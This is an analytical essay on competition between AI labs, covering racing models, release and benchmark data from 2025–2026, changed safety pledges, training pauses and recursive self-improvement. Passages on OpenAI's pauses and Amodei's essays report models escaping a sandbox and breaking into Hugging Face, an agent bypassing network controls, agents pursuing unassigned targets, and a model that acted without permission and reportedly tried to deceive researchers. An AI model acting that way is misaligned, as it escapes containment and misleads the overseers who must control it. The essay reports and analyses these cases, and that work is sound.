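An extra lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and Gan also assumes that it reduces each lab's share of the industry's hazard. If each lab's hazard instead stays the same, labs do not necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

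Gan measures the pressure to race by the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which a lab would accept a month's delay. Three labs under a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. When they compete, each requires 8.3 points, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. When safety rules leave this contest in place, labs undo part of the benefit by racing faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, a smaller drop than if the labs had not sped up.

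The two models differ on whether one firm's slowdown leads its rivals to slow down. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down, speed up or hardly react, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab gets anyway. With Gan's main numbers, rivals don't react to a small slowdown by one lab and slow down only partly after a large one. A company that slows down therefore can't count on others to follow.

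### Why the models disagree

How hard close rivals race depends largely on whether they compete for one final prize or earn profits as they go. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model both rewards together in *To regulate or not*. Developers work through a series of rounds that each bring a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Unsafe developers work faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they may lose everything in a setback.

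In their example, each round pays 4, the prize is 10,000 and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the ordinary payoff of 4. Unsafe behaviour then spreads unless the chance of a setback is above about 78%, even though everyone would be better off behaving safely once that chance exceeds 33%. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and safe developers do better unless both setbacks and detection are unlikely.

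*Racing to the Precipice* and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* both assume a single prize for the first to finish, which almost guarantees that a close race is dangerous in their models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn a stream of profits and can keep earning it if they slow down together. AI companies' earnings so far look more like a stream than a single prize. But a company that expects the next breakthrough to decide the race has the same incentives as a firm near the finish.

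It also matters who suffers from a disaster. If only the careless firm does, its rivals can stay cautious and may even gain from its failure. If everyone does, caution protects a firm less because its rivals' risks remain. This is why firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model may race at an expected loss. But a shared disaster also gives rivals a reason to slow down, and the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on this. Sharing the disaster can encourage restraint if firms can respond to each other, but it mostly adds to the pressure if they choose only once. Han and colleagues found that sharing the setback did not change their main results. The developers in their model imitate whatever has been working and don't plan ahead, so they may miss the benefit of a shared interest in avoiding disaster.

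*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the distance between rivals and the value of winning as separate variables, and a follower that quickly matches the leader may reduce both. In the paper's model, two states each weigh a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing against the fear that the other will win. When the states are nearly level, racing is the dominant outcome unless they think a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh that fear. If winning brings a smaller advantage, the prospect of a less severe catastrophe is enough to make both pause. Fast-following therefore makes racing more likely by narrowing the gap and less likely by reducing the value of winning. If the states still believe that the winner will take everything, it only makes racing more likely.

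## How have AI companies behaved when leads were short?

If short leads calm the race, companies should take their time over releases, test at length and be able to pause without losing much. If short leads drive it, releases should come close together, and companies should test less and abandon promises to stop. Companies' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 provides evidence for both, though more of it points to racing.

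### Faster releases

The table lists the main models from the three leading companies and leaves out most of their smaller ones. Dates up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI, and most later dates come from Artificial Analysis.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2025 | o3 (16 April) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Opus 4 (22 May) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) |
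| July–December 2025 | GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (13 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | Opus 4.1 (5 August), Opus 4.5 (24 November) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) |
| January–June 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February), GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (23 April) | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) |
| July–18 November 2026 | GPT-5.6 (July), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Fable 5.1 (by September), Opus 5.5 (by October), Fable 5.2 (November) | Gemini 4 Argon (30 September), Carbon (28 October), Neon (18 November) |

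Anthropic clearly sped up its releases. From Opus 4 to Fable 5, the gaps between its top models were 75, 111, 73, 70, 42 and 12 days. OpenAI's gaps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 ranged from 28 to 98 days, with no clear trend.

Google's release pace changed most abruptly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes Argon as Google's first proprietary model above its small Flash class in over seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Neon scored only one point higher than the three-week-old Carbon, but a lower setting of Neon matched Carbon for less than half the cost per task. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reports that Google also replaced Argon with Neon in its Gemini app seven weeks after Argon's launch.

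Releases from different companies also came close together. Between 8 and 16 July 2026, SpaceXAI (which makes the Grok models), OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot all launched frontier models. On 5 February, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. The shared date could easily be chance, though it looks like an attempt to spoil a rival's launch. If the companies had picked weekdays at random for the 28 releases in the table, there would have been about a 40% chance that two of them would release on the same day at least once.

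More releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can divide the same improvement among more versions. Smaller steps may even be easier to test, since each model differs less from the one before. The release dates are therefore better evidence that companies want to respond to rivals' models than that they are developing models faster.

### How often first place changed hands

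Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, which covers the autumn of 2026 as well as the earlier months. The table shows who ranked first on each date with an available ranking. The January ranking comes from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, the May one from the Chinese site lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, and the July one from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

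| Date in 2026 | First | Best model from another company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) |
| 31 May | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
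| 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) |

First place passed between companies at least three times, and Google held it for less than three weeks. On each of the first five dates, the leader was ahead by one point. Fable 5 led by four points in June, but GPT-5.6 Sol then cut that lead to one.

Some of the movement comes from changes to the index itself. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 on 4 September, sooner than planned, because the frontier was moving so quickly, according to its announcement. Version 5, which replaced it on 27 October, used different questions. Argon and GPT-6 Astra had tied at 53 points on version 4.2, but on version 5 Argon scored 50 and Astra 57, a gap seven times as large as the usual margin for first place.

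These changes confirm that leads are short, but they don't show that companies are rushing as a result, because companies that all worked at a leisurely pace would also overtake one another.

### Shorter tests and a dropped promise

The clearest public case of shortened testing is from early in this period. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some safety testers only days with its new models, whereas GPT-4's testers had had months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. GPT-4 also had the longest lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly a year from March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The next longest, o1's, lasted just over three months. Testing time and leads shrank together, which fits the racing view, though better tools would have shortened testing anyway.

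The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training", as PC Gamer quotes it, if its models advanced faster than it could put safety measures in place. Anthropic dropped that requirement in version 3.0, in February 2026. It now promises instead to publish safety evaluations and "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which are goals it will grade itself against.

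Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to Futurism. Careful developers would also lose the ability to do useful safety research, because they would be studying outdated models.

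This is almost exactly the racing argument, which Amodei had already made about the United States and China. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts the logic but points out that nobody forced the company to act on it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race they now cite. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

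Anthropic gave up a promise that had helped its reputation, which suggests the pressure was real. Its stated reason is harder to check, because a company that wanted more freedom to earn money would also find it easier to blame its rivals.

### OpenAI stops some of its work

Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them one by one. This was roughly what Anthropic had said made no sense for one company to do alone. In the same month, OpenAI reported pausing internal access to another model, built for long tasks, after it failed in ways that pre-release tests had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI,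 2026).

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore slowed down partly because of its own rule, which was similar to the one Anthropic had dropped.

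OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was also expanding its automatic monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing as the activity it watched. The company wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

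OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network controls and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and internal tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to restart the training run involved, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

OpenAI also held back a nearly finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Astra was more persistent than its predecessor but also more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and the model had reportedly tried to deceive the company's researchers during testing (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

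OpenAI's pauses show that a company in a close race can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals. Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the pauses don't show that short leads had made OpenAI feel safe, because it acted after accidents and under pressure from lawmakers and its own staff. Several senior safety staff had already left by August, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios more researchers would have gone if OpenAI had not paused.

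Anthropic slowed some of its work after its models broke out of test environments. 北京商报 reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and suspended non-essential training.

### Did OpenAI pay for pausing?

OpenAI lost little or no rank. In mid-July it was second on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind Anthropic. On 27 October, after both training pauses, it was again second, one point behind the leader. Google pushed it down to third the next day, and GPT-6.2 Astra brought it back to second in November.

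OpenAI did worse on Arena, a site that ranks models by the votes of users who compare anonymous answers. No OpenAI model was in the top eight in the week of 9 to 15 November, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. However, Claude Opus 4.6 was in the top eight nine months after its release, so these votes are a poor guide to who has the most capable model.

The effect on customers is unclear. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for outside developers kept running during the September pause, so nobody had to switch. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier. The missing GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed, but so may OpenAI's price cuts and the stronger models that Google and Anthropic had released. In the quarter that included the first pause, Anthropic's growth slowed rather than OpenAI's.

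The two training pauses did the companies little harm, as the calming view predicts, but they were an easy test of that view. One lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, while most estimates put open-weight developers four months or more behind. A break in training also affects products that customers won't see for some time, so a company may be able to make up the delay before then.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the larger sacrifice, because OpenAI could have been selling it within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the announcement, so it went without a better top model for up to seven weeks, about as long as a typical model keeps first place, and stayed near the front.

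### The calls for pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

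He isn't asking companies to stop training, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
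- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The other two depend on other companies and governments, so Amodei had not abandoned Kaplan's view that stopping alone is pointless. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay. Believing in a long lead evidently doesn't make everyone willing to slow down either. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

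*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes laws that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Amodei also admits that Anthropic faces a dilemma, because being ahead makes it easier to persuade others to adopt good practices but also speeds up the field. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to act on its principles.

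Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release while OpenAI sold a model with comparable hacking skills. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic has accepted a short-term disadvantage on some occasions and not on others. He also objects that a company racing to lead on both capability and safety encourages its rivals to race on both. In the two months or so after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and regained first place. That doesn't contradict Amodei's proposal, but the release dates show little sign of a slowdown.

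Some critics see calls for pacing as a way for the leading companies to protect their position. Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and was not worried enough to delay its share sale. If every company slowed by the same amount, the leader would stay ahead, and Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

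Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would restrain anyone. Amodei models them on bank supervisors, who work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator whom a company admits voluntarily has no such power, and may hope to work there one day.

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai looks at the timing of another Anthropic appeal for laboratories to slow or pause their research. Days earlier, the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a share sale that would value it at nearly $1 trillion. Suspicion about the timing is reasonable, because warnings about a product's dangers can advertise its power. But investors usually pay for growth, and a real slowdown would put growth at risk.

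Musk welcomed the proposal even though his SpaceXAI was six points behind Anthropic on the July index, which is some evidence that pacing would not help only the leader. But his approval committed him to nothing, and rules that are expensive to follow could protect all the established companies from newcomers. The essays are better evidence of what chief executives want their rivals to do than of what they will do themselves.

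### Would they have moved this fast anyway?

The pace may have causes other than short leads. If Amodei is right that AI now does much of the work of building new models, companies would have more to release even if no rival were close. New computing capacity would also give them more to release, and companies that have promised to pay for it need revenue from new products.

Investors matter too, because a top-ranked model makes a company's shares easier to sell, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing share sales by August 2026. Freedman expected market pressure to help determine how long any restraint lasted. But investor pressure can't easily explain why Google released models in the quickest succession, since it could rely on its advertising income and had more freedom to wait than either rival.

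Google may instead have been hurrying because it had fallen far behind. Argon scored 23 points more than Google's previous large model on the same index. Google also released both Argon and Carbon to selected users before the public. That could indicate haste, since it let Google announce a high score early, or caution, since OpenAI and Anthropic use limited releases as a safety measure. The release dates are consistent with both explanations.

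A fair test would compare similar companies with long and short leads, but only a few companies build frontier models, and they all face the same rivals, chip suppliers and investors. The closest comparison is between OpenAI's year in front with GPT-4 and 2026, when leads were shorter. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo eight months after GPT-4, but in 2026 it went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 in the same amount of time. The industry's revenue, its computing capacity and the usefulness of AI in research also grew between those periods, so shorter leads can't explain all of the faster pace.

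## Could AI that speeds up AI research turn a short lead into a lasting one?

The company with the best model might be able to use it to do AI research faster than its rivals, build a better model, and repeat the process until nobody could catch up. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Even a small chance of gaining such a lead can be reason enough for companies to rush. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the leading companies themselves expect an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

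### What a faster leader gains

If a leader's models make its research *s* times as fast, a lead of *m* months equals *s* × *m* months of progress at the old pace. At triple speed, a four-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, that lead would grow from about 5 points to 14.

Whether the lead also lasts longer depends on the follower's speed. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader's research triples in speed. The table shows where they stand a year later.

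| What the follower does | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the follower needs to close it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at the old pace | 28 | 28 months |
| Doubles its speed once it reaches the level at which the leader sped up | 20 | 10 months |
| Triples its speed once it reaches that level | 12 | 4 months |
| Triples its speed at the same moment as the leader | 4 | 6 weeks |

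The lead gets longer only in the first two rows, where the follower stays slower than the leader. In the third row the gap in capability triples, but the follower still arrives four months later. In the last row the lead shrinks to a third of its original length.

A four-month lag can become more important without getting longer. If research ran at ten times the old pace, four months would bring as much progress as more than three years did before.

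### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an early case for a lasting lead in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). A soft takeoff is a gradual AI transition, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a 30-year technological lead was enough to dominate others during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should have the same effect. A four-month lead is near the bottom of that range. Kokotajlo also thought a leading project could hold such a lead for several years by keeping its innovations secret.

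In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 new ideas a year. The follower is 3.6 months behind. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times as fast, the follower can close that gap in 11 days. The leader would need a lead of 300 ideas to stay 3.6 months ahead.

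Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp on to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the car that entered three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead. This describes projects that keep all their ideas to themselves. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in time shrinks a lot.

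The argument depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still gain a decisive lead. The leading companies are secretive now. When the evaluator METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed information that it thought "could accelerate other AI developers" from the published findings.

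In response to the 2019 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead technologically, but doubted that a company could. One difficulty is that a company that doesn't sell its innovations gives up income that its rivals can spend on research. Kokotajlo replied that investors could pay for several years of secrecy. That looks harder now that computing for research and future models takes more than half of Anthropic's revenue.

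Another reader suggested that a company could sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic do roughly this, though their customers can use distillation to learn something from the outputs.

Spying might also become less useful to followers. If a follower takes six months to steal a method and learn to use it while research moves three times as fast, the method will be as outdated as an 18-month-old method would have been at the earlier pace. Kokotajlo still thought this would help leaders, but he was no longer sure it would outweigh the tendency of leads to shrink as everyone speeds up.

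### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

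The published part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80% figure.

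Earlier evidence mostly concerned how much researchers used AI, which is a weaker guide to how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

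JS Denain of Epoch AI didn't think the companies' published figures were strong evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration was close (Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). OpenAI, for example, had reported that its researchers' spending on its coding agent, Codex, was doubling every month. Denain took this as a sign that researchers found the agent valuable, but noted that some might simply have switched to it from ChatGPT. He was speaking in September, before METR's assessment came out.

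Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), however, that Google DeepMind had measured no significant speed-up by October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing and organisational investment.

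At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News. The situation may have changed since October, or he may have been using the term loosely to mean any help from AI. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on measurements of capability.

### Has anyone's lead grown?

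If Anthropic had worked at double speed for a year while its rivals stayed at the old pace, it would have gained about 14 points on them. Public scores suggest a smaller gain. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.5 was 3 points behind the best public model in November 2025, and Fable 5 was less than a point ahead of it in June 2026. Anthropic had gained about 4 points in six and a half months, roughly half of what double speed would imply, though the scores are too uncertain for an exact figure.

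Followers were gaining too. Between late April and 1 September, the top public score rose by less than one point, while the best Chinese score rose by more than six points. In October, Google held first place on the Artificial Analysis index for a few weeks, shortly after reporting that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. More computing power and better organisation can evidently still close a gap.

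One explanation is that Anthropic's rivals have also sped up. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent labour for each workday of human labour. But if everyone had doubled their speed, the public frontier should also have risen faster, and up to September it was still rising in a straight line.

Another explanation is that the acceleration is mostly in models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the trend in Anthropic's public models could be a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The faster trend becomes clear only with METR's data on internal models. A longer lead might therefore be developing without the public seeing it.

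METR's estimate may also be too high. When it included models from every developer, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the index did understate the earlier models, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

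### Would computing power stop the acceleration?

Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so a shortage of computing could hold them back however fast they think. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing)

Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double Anthropic's overall progress, because the rest of that progress comes from growth in training compute. If computing stays fixed, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the speed-up in labour at about tenfold by now. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they get about 12 times as much done with the company's internal models.

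In this formula, extra labour always helps. But if labour is a poor substitute for computing, progress has a ceiling. The table compares Cotra's formula with a stricter one, 2 × labour × computing / (labour + computing), again with computing fixed at 1.

| Increase in labour | Algorithmic progress, Cotra's formula | Algorithmic progress, stricter formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
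| 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| No limit | No limit | 2.0 times |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thought a shortage of computing power was unlikely to stop the acceleration of AI research in its early stages, though it might later on. Researchers can, for example, run smaller experiments or get more out of the same chips.

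Evidence from Anthropic gives him some support. If Cotra is right that its algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, Anthropic is already at or above the ceiling in the stricter formula, though its growing supply of chips may have raised that ceiling. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

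If the acceleration stopped, a follower with enough computing power could reach the same point a few months later. The leader would have had a much larger advantage, but only temporarily.

### Followers with fewer chips

Having less computing power can keep a follower slower than the leader, which is the condition for a lasting lead. Suppose a follower has as many human researchers as the leader but only a quarter of the chips. By Cotra's formula, its algorithms improve at √(1 × ¼), or half the leader's speed. If AI agents do all the research, the chips have to run the agents as well as the experiments. The follower then has a quarter of the leader's research labour and a quarter of its computing power for experiments, so it moves at √(¼ × ¼), or a quarter of the leader's speed. Automating research therefore makes a shortage of chips more damaging, even if both companies have equally good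 models.

Computing for the final training run may be less of an obstacle. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations. To train most of these Claude models, a follower that knew Anthropic's methods would need at most about ten times the computing DeepSeek used for pre-training.

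Kaplan's figures can support either view of how long leads will last. If algorithms matter most, a company whose AI finds them well can pull ahead without a larger training run. But a rival can learn an algorithm from a published paper or a departing employee, whereas it has to buy its own data centre. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for research, which suggests that a shortage of computing will limit followers mainly in their experiments and in the number of agents they can run.

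### What the leader keeps to itself

A leading company can use a new model for research before anyone else has it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public could use Fable 5. If that version made research 1.5 times as fast as the best public model did, Anthropic would have gained about seven and a half weeks of progress in that time. A company that always had a better model in-house than its rivals could buy would keep gaining at this rate, even if it eventually released every model.

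The gain in speed could be largest when people are almost out of the process. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a human. Removing half of that waiting would make a session 1.7 times as fast, and removing all of it would make it five times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up less, because experiments still take time, but a company that no longer needed people in the process a few months before its rivals could get much further ahead of them. Anthropic is some way from that point. By its own count, AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

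Once the leader releases a model, its rivals can use it for their own research, but they have to pay more for it than the leader does. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid almost seven times what it cost the company to run models for them. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August, and few followers could afford that many at customer prices. A follower can avoid the mark-up by using a good open-weight model, but that model is somewhat weaker at research.

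Published methods also help followers, though the leader can read them just as easily. Like the wind in Kokotajlo's comparison, they push everyone forward and so shorten any lead, measured in months.

How much distillation shortens the lag depends on how quickly the follower can train. At the frontier's current pace, the follower that needed three months to copy each new model stayed 5.5 points behind. If the frontier moved three times as fast, that follower would be 12.5 points behind. A follower that had also tripled its speed would make that much progress in less than four months, but one still working at the old pace would need almost eleven.

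## What happens to the gap if the leader slows down or closes off access?

All the published lags come from a period when the leading companies were mostly moving as fast as they could. Today's lag is therefore the wrong number for planning a slowdown, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. The relevant number is how far behind Chinese developers would be if American ones slowed down, which depends on where Chinese progress comes from.

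tilmanr and Schaeffer divide it into two parts. Home-grown progress comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. Progress derived from the United States comes from distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, researchers returning from America, and the use of American models in Chinese research. If the leader slows down, the follower's home-grown progress continues, but it soon has less to copy.

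### A model of the gap

Suppose the leader gains *g* points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The follower gains *h* points a year from its own work, plus *k* points a year for each point of the gap:

follower's yearly gain = *h* + *k* × gap

With *k* at 1 and a gap of 8 points, the follower picks up 8 points a year from the leader. It picks up less as it gets closer, because there is less left to learn. The gap stops changing when both are moving at the same speed, which happens at

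settled gap = (*g* − *h*) / *k*

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of an 8-point gap and a frontier speed of 14 points a year, but the values of *h* and *k* are invented.

| Illustration | *g* | *h* | *k* | Gap after a year | Where the gap ends up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 14 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Leader slows, follower partly copies | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Leader slows, follower is wholly home-grown | 8 | 14 | 0 | 2 | Closes after 16 months |
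| Leader keeps its speed but closes access | 14 | 6 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 16 |

Before the leader slows down, the copying follower and the home-grown one are both 8 points behind, or about seven months, so nobody could tell them apart by their lag. After the slowdown, the copying follower never quite catches up, while the home-grown one catches up in 16 months and then goes ahead.

The lag in months is also misleading during a slowdown. After a year, the copying follower has nearly halved the gap in points. It is still more than six months behind because the leader now takes longer to gain each point.

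Smuggled chips, which tilmanr and Schaeffer count as derived, raise *h* rather than *k* in this model, because a chip is just as useful to a follower that has nearly caught up as to one that is far behind.

### How much is home-grown?

Past Chinese progress looks like that of a follower that learns from the leader. In the 16 months to January 2025, while they were closing a large gap, the best Chinese models gained roughly 25 points a year. Over the next ten months, when the gap was much smaller, they gained only 7 to 9 points a year. A follower that relied only on its own work would have had no particular reason to slow down as it caught up. But *k* covers everything a follower learns from the leader, including what it learns from published research, which stays available when accounts are blocked.

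The top public score barely rose between late April and September 2026, which made that summer something like a trial slowdown. Over that period, the gap to the best Chinese model fell from 10.7 points to 5.2. But the forecasting model predicts a gap of about 6.5 points whether the follower copies the leader or makes its own advances, so only a longer slowdown would clearly distinguish the two cases.

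Differences in computing power give another rough estimate. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. If a Chinese lab's own work moved at 14 / 1.9 = 7.4 points a year, *k* would have to be about 0.8 to hold the gap at 8 points. That is close to the invented values, though Parrack's figure is a guess.

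Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) distinguishes three ways for a developer with little computing power to keep up: inventing better methods, rebuilding the leader's methods or training on the leader's outputs. Epoch guesses that training on a leader's outputs might have the same effect as several times as much computing power, but probably not ten times as much. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

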